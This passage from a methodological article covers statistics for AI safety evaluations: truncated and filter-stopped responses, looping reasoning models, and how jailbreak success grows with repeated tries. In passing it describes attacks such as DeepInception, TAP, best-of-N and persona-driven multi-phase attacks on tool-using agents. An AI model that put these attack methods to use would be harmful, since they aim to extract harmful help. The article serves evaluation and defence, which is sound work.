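Resuming even ten of the stopped responses gives a narrower range than the worst-case bounds, but resuming more than a hundred adds little. Grouping the stopped responses by a guard model's score before sampling helps slightly. For instance, if 90% of one half and 30% of the other would turn harmful, drawing 25 from each half lowers the standard error from 1.9 to 1.8 points.

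The evaluator should try to finish every response in the sample, because replacing a difficult one with an easier one would bring back the original problem on a smaller scale. Some retries will probably fail. In the last round of retries that Li and colleagues ran for truncated tasks, 515 of 577 responses finished. If five of the 50 sampled responses reach a length limit before finishing, worst-case bounds can cover them. Each stands for four responses, so together they add a range of 2 points.

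### What counts as resuming

Since each token depends only on the prompt $x$ and the text before it, the probability of any continuation after token $t$ is

$$P(y_{t+1},\dots,y_n \mid x,\, y_{\le t}) = \prod_{j=t+1}^{n} P(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j})$$

If the evaluator feeds the same prompt and partial text back to the same model with the same settings, every factor in this product is the same as before the stop. The new text therefore comes from the distribution that the rest of the original response would have followed. The filter used only the prompt and the text up to token $t$, so once both are fixed, the stop gives no further information about what comes next.

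The settings include the system prompt, the temperature and the markers that separate turns. If the model reasoned before answering, the partial text includes that reasoning too. Saving the tokens is safer than saving the words, because converting the words back into tokens may split the last word differently.

Asking the model to "continue" in a new message turns the test into a two-turn attack, which may succeed more or less often than the original. In the detective novel example, the response reached its cap at "I will start with the night of the storm, when". If the evaluator resumes the response, the model generates the next token after "when". If the evaluator sends "continue" as a new message, the model receives a finished turn and a second request, and it might restart the story, summarise it or decline to reveal the ending.

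Rerunning the stopped prompts from the beginning also gives the wrong estimate of $b$. Suppose a model complies with a request half the time, and the filter stops it whenever it starts to comply. All the stopped responses would have become harmful, but the model will refuse in half of the reruns, so the estimate will be about 50% instead of 100%. An evaluator who can switch off the filter but cannot resume partial text should rerun a random sample of all the prompts and estimate the unsafe completion probability from those responses alone.

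Anyone who has a model's weights can resume a cut-off output from its exact text. Commercial interfaces are more restrictive. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a company that makes software for AI agents, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept a partly written response to extend. The conversation must end with a user message, according to the error message reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a user's post from June 2026.

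Agno's software now adds a user message automatically in these cases. That keeps products running, but an evaluator who uses it to try to resume a response will get a two-turn conversation and see no error.

A filter stop is harder to get past than a token cap. Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation after a filter stop, either by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered it or by clearing the history, and warns that continuing without a reset leads to more refusals. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that requests to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 also fail if a developer edits the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. An evaluator therefore cannot move saved reasoning into a changed conversation. For these models, only Anthropic, or a tester it gives special access, can draw a proper continuation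 sample of filtered responses.

### An audit that does not bound the error

Some evaluators have tried to show from the recorded verdicts alone that truncation had little effect on their results. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang checked nine open models in four test categories. For each of the 36 combinations of model and category, they multiplied the truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between truncated and finished trials. They call the product an upper bound on how far truncation could have shifted the pass rate, and treat anything below 0.04 as negligible.

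The product measures something else. Let $q$ be the pass rate among truncated trials and $a'$ the pass rate among finished ones. The pass rate over all trials is $(1-r)a' + rq$, so

$$\big[(1-r)a' + rq\big] - a' = r\,(q-a')$$

The right-hand side is the audit's product with its sign kept. It is the difference between the pass rate over all trials and the complete-case rate, which is how much the result would change if the evaluator dropped the truncated trials. The first rate includes the verdicts on unfinished text as given and the second excludes them, so the difference cannot show whether those verdicts were right.

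Suppose 30% of trials are truncated, and 90% of both truncated and finished trials pass. The truncated share multiplied by the difference in pass rates is then zero. But if every truncated trial that passed would have turned harmful later, the true pass rate is 63%, 27 percentage points below the reported rate.

Of the 36 products, 35 were below 0.04. The table shows the results for harmful requests, where a pass means the judge found no harmful help. The last column adds a true upper bound on the fall in the pass rate, assuming that later text cannot undo harm. This is the most the pass rate could fall if every truncated trial that passed had turned harmful and every finished trial had passed.

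| Model | Truncated | Difference in pass rate | Audit's product | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.9% | −0.44 | 0.101 | 0.128 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | −0.12 | 0.017 | 0.123 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.0% | −0.26 | 0.031 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | −0.32 | 0.038 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.6% | −0.22 | 0.019 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.0% | −0.20 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
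| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.2% | −0.26 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.0% | −0.16 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.9% | −0.08 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Wang, Yu and Zhang attribute the one high product, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, to a fault that sometimes made the model produce endless accent marks. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a clearer example of the audit's weakness. Its product is small because its truncated and finished trials passed at similar rates, but its possible fall is almost as large as Qwen3-30B-A3B's.

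All nine differences are negative, so the judge found harmful help more often in truncated responses than in finished ones. This fits the other evidence that refusals are short and that length caps mostly cut off compliant answers. It is also a reason to doubt the pass verdicts on truncated responses, since some may have been compliant answers cut off before the harmful part.

The conclusion that truncation did little damage still holds for most of the study. In 28 of the 36 combinations, less than 4% of trials were truncated, so wrong verdicts on those trials could not have moved the pass rate by 0.04. In the other eight, the truncation rate was at least 8.6%. If verdicts on unfinished text can be wrong in either direction, the worst-case shift in the pass rate is at least half the truncation rate, which is more than 0.04 in all eight. Five of these combinations involve harmful requests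 and three involve following detailed instructions.

Since the weights of all nine models are public, Wang, Yu and Zhang could resume truncated trials from the exact text. With fifty random continuations in each of the eight combinations, they could estimate the shift in each pass rate with a 95% margin of error of at most about 3 points, which is within their threshold.

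## How should a reasoning model be scored if it never gives a final answer?

A reasoning model writes a trace in which it works through the request, then a marker that closes the trace, then its final answer. If the marker never comes, there is no answer to judge. A larger token budget solves this if the model only needed more tokens to finish, but if the model is stuck in a loop, the evaluator has to decide how to score the prompt without an answer. One open model left more than a third of the prompts in a safety benchmark unanswered, and its unsafe rate ranges from 12% to 48% depending on how the evaluator counts them.

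### Scoring the trace, the answer or both

Latif and colleagues define three measures for harmful requests. "Ans" judges only the final answer. "Any" judges the trace and the answer separately and counts the response as unsafe if either is unsafe. "Full" gives the judge the whole output at once. They also report answer coverage, the share of responses with a readable final answer. For $n$ prompts with one response each, let $a_i$ be 1 if response $i$ has a readable answer and 0 if not, and let $h_i^{\text{tr}}$ and $h_i^{\text{ans}}$ be the judge's verdicts on its trace and answer:

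$$\text{Ans} = \frac{\sum a_i h_i^{\text{ans}}}{\sum a_i}, \qquad \text{Any} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \max\big(h_i^{\text{tr}},\, a_i h_i^{\text{ans}}\big), \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum a_i$$

In the detective novel example, suppose the model names the culprit in its trace while deciding whether to reveal the ending, and then declines. Ans scores this response 0, while Any and Full score it 1. If the trace names the culprit but never closes, Any and Full still score it 1, but Ans excludes the response, which makes Ans a complete-case rate.

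Any can be lower than Ans because the two have different denominators. If 50 of 100 responses have answers, 20 of those answers are unsafe, and 5 other responses have an unsafe trace, Ans is 40% (20 of 50) and Any is 25% (25 of 100). Full can also contradict Ans because it comes from a separate call to the judge. In one test, the judge labelled the answer unsafe but the whole output safe in 41 of 1,600 responses.

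Whether the trace should count depends on who can see it. Commercial providers usually hide it, but anyone who runs an open model can read it. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scored traces and answers from 15 reasoning models on 41,000 prompts each. Every model's traces were more harmful on average than its answers, though by at most 0.03 points on a five-point scale. But in some serious cases, a model worked out harmful details in its trace and then refused, and Ans would score those responses as safe.

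### An unsafe rate between 12% and 48%

Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, a small open model trained for reasoning, on two sets of harmful requests. The last row of the table gives the result for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size that writes no reasoning trace and answered every prompt.

| | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,200 | 436 |
| Recorded answers (coverage) | 765 (63.8%) | 358 (82.1%) |
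| Unsafe answers | 140 | 52 |
| Unsafe rate if missing answers count as safe | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Unsafe rate among recorded answers (Ans) | 18.3% | 14.5% |
| Unsafe rate if missing answers count as unsafe | 47.9% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.8% | 19.3% |

When scored by Ans, VibeThinker-3B looks safer than Llama on both sets, but Llama's rate lies within the worst-case bounds on both. On AILuminate, the ranking reverses if more than 122 of the 435 missing answers (28%) would have been unsafe. That share is plausible, at about one and a half times the unsafe rate among the recorded answers.

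Some other rankings don't depend on what the missing answers would have been. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score of 10.8% on AILuminate is below VibeThinker-3B's lower bound. The older VibeThinker-1.5B gave unsafe answers to at least 52.8% of the prompts, which is above VibeThinker-3B's upper bound.

The traces give some information about the unanswered prompts. The judge found unsafe content in 20.8% of VibeThinker-3B's traces on AILuminate, so Any must lie between 20.8% and 32.5%. But the judge read at most 6,000 characters of each text, about a tenth of the median unclosed response, which ran to about 58,000.

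Coverage figures are comparable only if they count the same thing. This study counts empty outputs and prompts blocked by the provider as covered and safe. GPT-5.5 returned nothing on 115 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts, and OpenAI blocked another 96, yet the study reports its coverage as 100%. On SORRY-Bench, the judge had text to read for only 79.3% of GPT-5.5's responses, less than VibeThinker-3B's 82.1%. The empty outputs may have been cut-offs, because the test allowed GPT-5.5 only 1,024 tokens and OpenAI counts hidden reasoning towards the cap.

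### Why the answers were missing

VibeThinker-3B had a cap of 12,000 tokens. At a typical four or five characters per token, 58,000 characters is about the length of a response that reaches the cap, so the cap probably ended most of the unclosed traces. But a higher cap would not have helped much. In 87% of the unclosed AILuminate responses, a 120-character passage appeared at least three times, which happened in none of the responses that closed their trace.

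The loops came from greedy decoding. Latif and colleagues also ran the model on 200 prompts from the two sets with random sampling at a temperature of 0.6. (A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely.) It answered 97.1% of the time, even with a lower cap of 8,192 tokens. In a greedy run, it answered 145 of the same 200 prompts, or 72.5%.

The recovered answers may have been riskier than the rest. Under the same judge, 11.0% of recorded answers were unsafe in the greedy run and 16.6% were unsafe with sampling. But the greedy run recorded only 145 answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

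Looping is common in open reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if the same long phrase appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. One small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. The paper's proposed explanation is that when the next useful step is hard to learn, a model spreads its probability over many candidate steps, so an easy step such as restating a known fact becomes the most probable. Greedy decoding then picks that step repeatedly, and each repetition makes the next more likely.

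### Thinking on and off in the same model

Qwen3 models can run with or without a reasoning trace, so Latif and colleagues could compare the two modes on identical weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes. Coverage with thinking on was at least 98%, and the increase remains at every size even if all the missing answers count as safe. At 8B, though, the increase narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.0535$).

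They also repeated the comparison using only the prompts the model answered in both modes. Subtracting one set of counts from the other shows how the model answered the dropped prompts with thinking off.

| Model size | Unsafe, thinking off | Unsafe, thinking on | Prompts unanswered with thinking on | Of those, unsafe with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 29 | 21 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 12 | 6 |
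| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 31 | 15 or 16 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 10 | 2 |

Of the 82 prompts that went unanswered with thinking on, 44 or 45 drew an unsafe answer with thinking off, compared with about 24 expected if the prompts had been typical. The missing answers were therefore concentrated among prompts the model was already likely to comply with.

Comparing only prompts answered in both modes removes these riskier ones. For the 0.6B model, this lowers the unsafe rate with thinking off from 47.1% to 46.7% and widens the gap between modes from 5.7 to 6.2 points. The change is small because few answers were missing. The same kind of selection could change the result substantially at VibeThinker-3B's coverage.

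The increases in Any were larger, between 5.2 and 13.4 points, partly because of how the measure works. With thinking off there is no trace, so only the answer can make a response count as unsafe.

### Does a missing answer have an outcome?

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when patients die before a planned measurement, such as a quality-of-life score at two years. They call it truncation by death, although the patients stay in the dataset, unlike in the other statistical sense of truncation. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, argues that these scores "are not missing; they are undefined". A dead patient has no quality of life to record, unlike a patient who skips an appointment. Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, therefore class death as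 an intercurrent event, not as missing data.

Comparing only the survivors can give the wrong answer even in a randomised trial. Rubin divides patients into four groups, called principal strata, by whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it. The table gives quality-of-life scores for each group in an invented example, along with the matching groups of prompts for a comparison of two models.

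| Share of patients | Score if treated | Score if untreated | Matching prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 700 | Both models answer |
| 40% | 600 | Dies | Only model 1 answers |
| 20% | Dies | 800 | Only model 2 answers |
| 20% | Dies | Dies | Neither answers |

The treated survivors average 700 and the untreated survivors average 750, so the treatment seems to reduce quality of life. Yet it adds 200 points for the only patients who have a score either way. The averages mislead because they describe different people. Rubin's solution is to estimate the effect within the group that would survive under both conditions:

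$$E\big[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid A(1) = A(0) = 1\,\big]$$

For models, $Y$ is the verdict on the answer, $A$ records whether there was an answer, and 1 and 0 stand for the two models or modes. The Qwen3 comparison on prompts answered in both modes estimates this quantity. Comparing VibeThinker-3B's 18.3% with Llama's 21.8% does not, because VibeThinker-3B's rate covers only the 765 prompts it answered, while Llama's covers all 1,200. The matching comparison would use Llama's rate on those 765 prompts.

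A prompt can move between these groups from one run to the next, even under greedy decoding. Latif and colleagues compared responses from two greedy runs with the same recorded settings and found that at most 1% were identical. The groups also change with the token budget. The prompts that both models answer within 4,000 tokens differ from those they both answer within 32,000, so a score that changes with the budget may reflect the different prompts. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) similarly points out that the group of patients who would survive under either treatment can change as follow-up continues.

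Another option is to give the missing answer a value. Latif and colleagues counted a response with no final answer as safe when they built one of their training sets, but during training they gave it a reward of zero, the same as a fully harmful answer. Both choices are defensible, since a response stuck in a loop helps neither attackers nor other users. But Rubin objects that assigning a number to an undefined outcome mixes facts with value judgments, and a reader who sees only the final rate cannot separate them.

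VibeThinker-3B's results are clearer when reported as three outcomes. On AILuminate, 12% of its responses gave an unsafe answer, 52% gave a safe one and 36% gave none. If the repetitive reasoning traces would never have ended, only about 57 of the 435 missing answers are censored in the usual sense. The share of prompts that draw an unsafe answer under greedy decoding is then between 11.7% and 16.4%, which is below Llama's 21.8%. Latif and colleagues are right that a lower share would not make the model safer in any useful sense, because the model is looping rather than refusing. Someone who runs it with random sampling will usually get an answer, and Pipis and colleagues note that most providers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops.

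### Larger budgets and forced answers

If a slow trace needs 15,000 tokens to finish, a cap of 12,000 cuts off the answer and a cap of 20,000 reveals it. A higher cap rarely helps with a loop, because models seldom escape once they start to repeat themselves, according to earlier evidence cited in *DTS* (2025), a paper on more efficient reasoning. *DTS* itself identifies repetition by whether a response reached the token limit, which cannot distinguish a loop from a slow answer. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at the text, as Latif and colleagues did.

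Some evaluators force an answer instead. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that kept reasoning indefinitely on a noticeable share of prompts, so its evaluation capped every reasoning trace at 32,000 tokens. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, did the same in a safety test. If a trace was still open after 16,384 tokens, they inserted the marker that ends reasoning and let the model write up to 1,024 more tokens, so that every prompt had an answer to score.

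Scoring the final answer the model would have given is a hypothetical strategy in E9(R1)'s terms. That answer depends on how the evaluator obtains it, and raising the temperature or switching thinking off might produce a different answer.

For slow traces, a forced answer is probably close to the one the model would have given. Ri and colleagues cut traces from four open models at a fifth of their length and sampled eight final answers from each fragment. Answers from the same fragment nearly always agreed on whether to refuse, and more thinking rarely changed the decision. The majority decision also stayed the same for between 70% and 97% of prompts when thinking was switched off.

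When turning thinking on did change responses, the direction depended on the model. Qwen3-8B and two others complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found a much larger effect in GPT-OSS-120B, on harmful requests whose parts were scattered through a long text. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) suggests that studies disagree about reasoning and safety because some use attacks aimed specifically at the reasoning, but this cannot explain the difference between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which Ri and colleagues tested on the same prompts. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that cutting a trace short shifts every model's apparent safety in the same direction.

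A model stuck in a loop would never answer on its own, so a forced answer can't approximate the answer it would have given. The forced answer represents what users would receive only if the product ends long reasoning traces in the same way.

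## What does a run of failed attempts say about the risk?

The cut-offs discussed so far end a single response, but an evaluation can also stop after too few responses. An attacker can repeat or reword a request after a refusal, and may need only one harmful response. If an evaluator stops after ten tries without harm, the eleventh might have succeeded. The number of tries needed is then a censored observation, because the evaluator knows only that it is more than ten. What those ten failures imply about 100 or 1,000 tries depends on how much the risk varies between prompts, and short tests measure that variation poorly.

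### Fifty prompts with ten tries each

Suppose an evaluator gives each of 50 prompts up to ten tries and stops at the first harmful response. Ten prompts succeed, after 40 tries in total, and the other 40 prompts fail all ten tries. The attack success rate (ASR) within ten tries is 20%, which needs no correction because every prompt had the same limit. Estimating the rate within 100 tries requires an assumption about the risk per try.

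The simplest assumption is that every try on every prompt has the same independent risk $p$. The standard estimate divides the successes by all the tries, including the failed ones:

$$\hat p = \frac{10}{40 + 40\times 10} = \frac{10}{440} \approx 2.3\%$$

(Leaving out the 40 failed prompts would give a complete-case rate for tries of 10/40, or 25%.) If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, so the projected ASR at 100 tries is 90%.

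Now suppose only a fifth of the prompts are vulnerable and the rest can never succeed. The ten successes then already include every vulnerable prompt, so the ASR stays at 20% however long the attacker continues.

The timing of the successes is only weak evidence for which assumption is right. With a shared risk of 2.3%, they would fall almost evenly across the ten tries, with an average position of 5.3. The observed average is 4.0, but with ten successes its standard error is about 0.9, so the difference could be chance. The best-fitting model with two groups puts 23% of prompts in the vulnerable group, slightly more than a fifth, because ten tries may have missed one or two vulnerable prompts.

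Real prompts differ in risk. Nguyen and colleagues tested DeepInception, an attack that hides a request inside a nested science-fiction story, on the model Vicuna-7B. The attack succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one response each, and on 66% with five. If every request had carried the same 32% risk, at least one of five independent responses would have succeeded on about 85% of them.

Recent frontier models show a similar pattern. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used TAP, an attack in which a second model searches through rewritten prompts. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step. The study concludes that further rewriting has diminishing returns. But later steps would produce fewer successes even if a given prompt's chance of success stayed the same at every step, because the easiest prompts would succeed first and leave the harder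 ones.

### What zero successes can rule out

When a prompt has failed $n$ times without a success, its estimated risk is zero, but its true risk may not be. The usual 95% upper limit is the risk at which $n$ failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if n tries all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per try is about 3/n. After 100 failures, the limit is about 3%. After ten, the rule gives 30% and the exact calculation 26%. Later harm could still be likely, because at a risk of 3% per try, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of another 100 tries would succeed.

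An evaluator would be wrong to pool the 40 failed prompts in the example and report an upper limit of 3/400, or 0.75%, because the evaluator chose those prompts after seeing that they had failed. If all 50 prompts share a risk of 2.3%, these 40 also have a risk of 2.3%, which is above that limit.

Bootstrap intervals also hide the uncertainty when no attempt succeeds. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on repeated jailbreak attempts, notes that the interval then runs from 0% to 0%, because resampling zeros produces only zeros. The exact 95% upper limit in the paper's case was 3.6%.

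A single round of attempts can miss successes that repeated sampling finds. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 50 requests from Llama 2-7B, without a jailbreak. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100, their language-model judge found at least one success for half the requests, and an informal manual check put the share at about 42%. If every response had the same 0.7% chance of success, about half the requests would succeed at least once in 100 responses, but a single round of 50 requests would produce no successes about 70% of the time.

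### How the spread of risk changes the projection

Between one shared risk and a group of invulnerable prompts lie models in which the risk varies continuously. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The ASR within $N$ tries is then

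$$\text{ASR}(N) = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\, \beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\, \beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. When $N$ is large, the share of prompts that still resist shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have a risk close to zero, so the ASR climbs slowly. (Feng and colleagues' discussion at one point says the reverse, but this is what their formula implies.)

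Each row of the table fits the example's 20% within ten tries.

| Assumption about the risk per try | Projected ASR at 100 tries |
|---|---|
| The same for every prompt | 90% |
| Beta distribution, $\alpha = 1$ | 71% |
| Beta distribution, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 61% |
| Beta distribution, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 36% |
| A fifth of prompts vulnerable, the rest at zero | 20% |

More tries per prompt help to choose between these rows. Feng and colleagues tried each of 159 HarmBench requests 100 times, estimated $\alpha$, and predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries. Across three attacks, two models and two judges, their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each prompt's observed success rate as its true risk, was off by 12.04 points because it assigns zero risk to any prompt with no successes in 100 tries. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR at 1,000 tries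 was 92.6%. The simpler method predicted 77.2%, and their Beta method predicted 89.4%.

That is good evidence for projecting ten times further than the data, but not for much longer projections, where the prompts with the lowest risk matter most. Other researchers dispute the shape of the distribution. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) fits a log-normal distribution instead and finds that the ASR does not follow a clean power law. *Depth, Not Breadth* found two clusters of prompts, one that succeeded on nearly every try and one that rarely did, which a single Beta curve cannot represent. Many prompts never succeeded in 100 tries, so that paper added a group with zero risk. But no finite number of failures can distinguish zero risk from a one-in-a-million risk, so the size of that group depends partly on the chosen model.

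This is also a reason to be cautious about stopping when the curve flattens. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, sampled one to five responses per prompt from small models and labelled them with simple automatic rules. They found that sampling one response understates vulnerability and that sampling about three reveals most of the vulnerability they could observe. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, however, the curves were still rising at 100.

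### A lower bound on the number of tries

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, make the number of tries itself the measure of safety. Their time-to-unsafe-sampling for prompt $i$ is the number of the first response that an automatic classifier labels unsafe:

$$T_i = \min\{\,j \ge 1 : Y_i^{\,j} = 1\,\}$$

Here $Y_i^{\,j}$ is 1 if the $j$-th response is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a prompt with a risk of one in a million, $T_i$ is usually larger than the number of tries that is practical to run. Davidov and colleagues therefore compute a lower bound $\hat L$ from the text of a new prompt rather than estimate $T_i$ exactly. For about 90% of prompts, the first unsafe response comes no earlier than try $\hat L$. A bound of 1 would always be correct but useless, so they try to make $\hat L$ as high as the evidence allows.

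The first stage trains a model to predict, for each prompt $x$, the number of tries $\hat q_\tau(x)$ by which the chance of at least one unsafe response reaches $\tau$. If the risk is 1% per try, the chance reaches 10% at try 11. These predictions can be badly wrong, so a second stage checks them on fresh prompts and adjusts $\tau$.

The second stage has a limited budget of responses, which the researchers allocate in advance. For each prompt, they work out how many tries a check would take, up to a fixed maximum. They then randomly select which prompts get all of their tries, and the rest get none. Fewer tries could leave a check unfinished, and extra tries would add nothing. The chance of selection, $\pi_i$, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries required, so a prompt that needs four times as many tries is half as likely to be selected, unless the budget covers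 every prompt.

Each selected prompt then stands for the similar ones that got no tries, as in inverse-probability weighting. With $n$ prompts in this stage and $C_i$ as the number of tries allowed, the estimated share of prompts that turn unsafe before the predicted bound is

$$\hat m(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\pi_i}\,\mathbf{1}\{\min(T_i, C_i) < \hat q_\tau(x_i) \le C_i\}$$

For example, suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-four chance of being selected, and 25 of the selected ones turn unsafe too early. The estimated miss rate is 25 × 4 / 1,000, or 10%. Davidov and colleagues choose the largest $\tau$ for which the estimate stays within 10% at that $\tau$ and at every smaller one. The bound for a new prompt is the prediction at that $\tau$, which requires no sampling from the language model.

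They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, the bound holds for at least this share of new prompts:

$$0.90 - \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest weight any prompt can have. This holds for any language model and however poor the first-stage predictions are, although poor predictions can make the bounds too low to be informative. The prompts must be independent draws from one distribution, but successive responses to the same prompt may depend on each other.

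The number of tries allowed can vary with the prompt, but it should not depend on the responses. An evaluator may still stop at the first unsafe response, because $T_i$ is then known. But if the evaluator gives up early on prompts that draw firm refusals and adds tries where refusals seem less firm, the abandoned prompts are probably safer than the others. The censoring is then informative, and weights based on the prompt alone no longer correct for it.

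### The test on Llama 3.2

The main experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, and 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. The model completed each sentence from its first half, and the Detoxify classifier labelled the completion toxic or not. The researchers set aside a fifth of the prompts for calibration and another fifth for testing. They sampled 500 completions for each training prompt and about 30 million in all.

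They compared average calibration budgets from 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt, with five runs at each. With the optimised allocation, the bounds held for close to the intended 90% of test prompts at every budget, and larger budgets gave higher, more informative bounds. At small budgets, a simpler allocation that ignored the prompts produced bounds that failed too often and varied widely between runs. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious on these prompts but not cautious enough in a separate test on simulated data, so an evaluator cannot assume that they will always be cautious enough. Calibration at the largest budget took about 1.8 hours on four graphics processors.

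The guarantee is somewhat weaker than the observed result. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, a largest weight of 2 and $\delta$ = 5%, the formula subtracts about 4.4 points, leaving a guaranteed share of 85.6%.

Davidov and colleagues also warn that the 90% applies to all prompts together. It may not hold among the prompts with the highest bounds, which a developer would most like to call safe. The experiment measured toxic completions of ordinary sentences, not compliance under jailbreaks, and it treated the classifier's labels as correct. A new kind of attack changes the distribution of prompts, so an evaluator would have to recalibrate.

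### Attack strategies as the unit of time

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, count whole attack strategies rather than single responses. They tested tool-using AI agents on 44 harmful scenarios from the AgentHarm benchmark, each in four wordings. One language model invented a persona and split the harmful task into phases, and another talked to the agent in that persona. An attack succeeded once judges marked every phase complete. For each wording, the researchers tried up to ten strategies of up to ten turns and stopped at the first success.

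Talokar and colleagues plot the cumulative share of cases broken as more strategies are tried, as a Kaplan–Meier "discovery curve". The time to the event is the number of strategies tried, and cases with no success after ten are censored. Kaplan–Meier suits counts of strategies better than counts of tokens, because a refusal ends one strategy without preventing the next, so it is not a competing event. But because every case has the same limit of ten, the curve is the observed share of successes so far. Survival analysis would change the estimate only if some runs had crashed early, say after three or four strategies.

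Each strategy is also cut off after ten turns. A conversation that has not completed every phase by then counts as a failed strategy, even if one more turn would have finished the task. The curves therefore show the risk from strategies of at most ten turns.

To summarise a curve in one number, Talokar and colleagues add up its height at each strategy:

$$\text{RMJD}(10) = \sum_{s=1}^{10} P(\text{success by strategy } s)$$

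The name stands for Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. A success on the first strategy contributes ten points, a success on the tenth contributes one, and a failure contributes none. With tries in place of strategies, the 50-prompt example scores (10 × 11 − 40)/50, or 1.4. If all ten successes had come on the tenth try, it would score 0.2, with the same 20% ASR. By this measure, Qwen3-Next was the easiest to jailbreak of the five models tested, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant.

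They also estimated hazard ratios for six languages relative to English. A ratio of 0.5 means that, when all earlier strategies have failed, the next one is about half as likely to succeed as in English. The 95% interval was 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu on Qwen3-Next and 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash. Thirteen of the 18 intervals contained 1, including all six for GPT-5.1. Talokar and colleagues found that in Telugu the model often used the tools imperfectly and failed to complete the harmful task, so the low ratio does not show that it was more careful in that language.

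A single hazard ratio relies on the proportional-hazards assumption that an effect stays constant over time, which failed in an earlier study of conversations. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) analysed 36,951 turns from nine models that had first answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight challenges. It measured time to the first wrong answer, not to harm, and censored conversations that were still correct after eight challenges. The effects of several measures of topic change varied over the conversation.

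### Comparing attacks at the same budget

Some attacks' success rates rise faster than others' with repeated attempts, so the ranking of two attacks can depend on how many attempts the evaluator makes. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with rewriting, an attack in which the target model rephrases the request over several rounds. Under the original settings, rewriting ran five separate searches with up to 25 responses, while DeepInception got one response. Rewriting succeeded 64% of the time and DeepInception 32%. When they gave DeepInception five responses and limited rewriting to one search with at most five, rewriting's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%.

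The number of responses may not fully explain the reversal, because a single search also gives rewriting one starting point instead of five. Still, the two results show that either percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) deal with this by giving every attack the same maximum number of calls to the target model and plotting the attack success rate (ASR) at every number of calls up to that maximum. They compared TAP with best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request, on Llama-3.1-8B. TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls, but best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% at 100. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where random text changes overtook a trained attack model by the fifteenth try.

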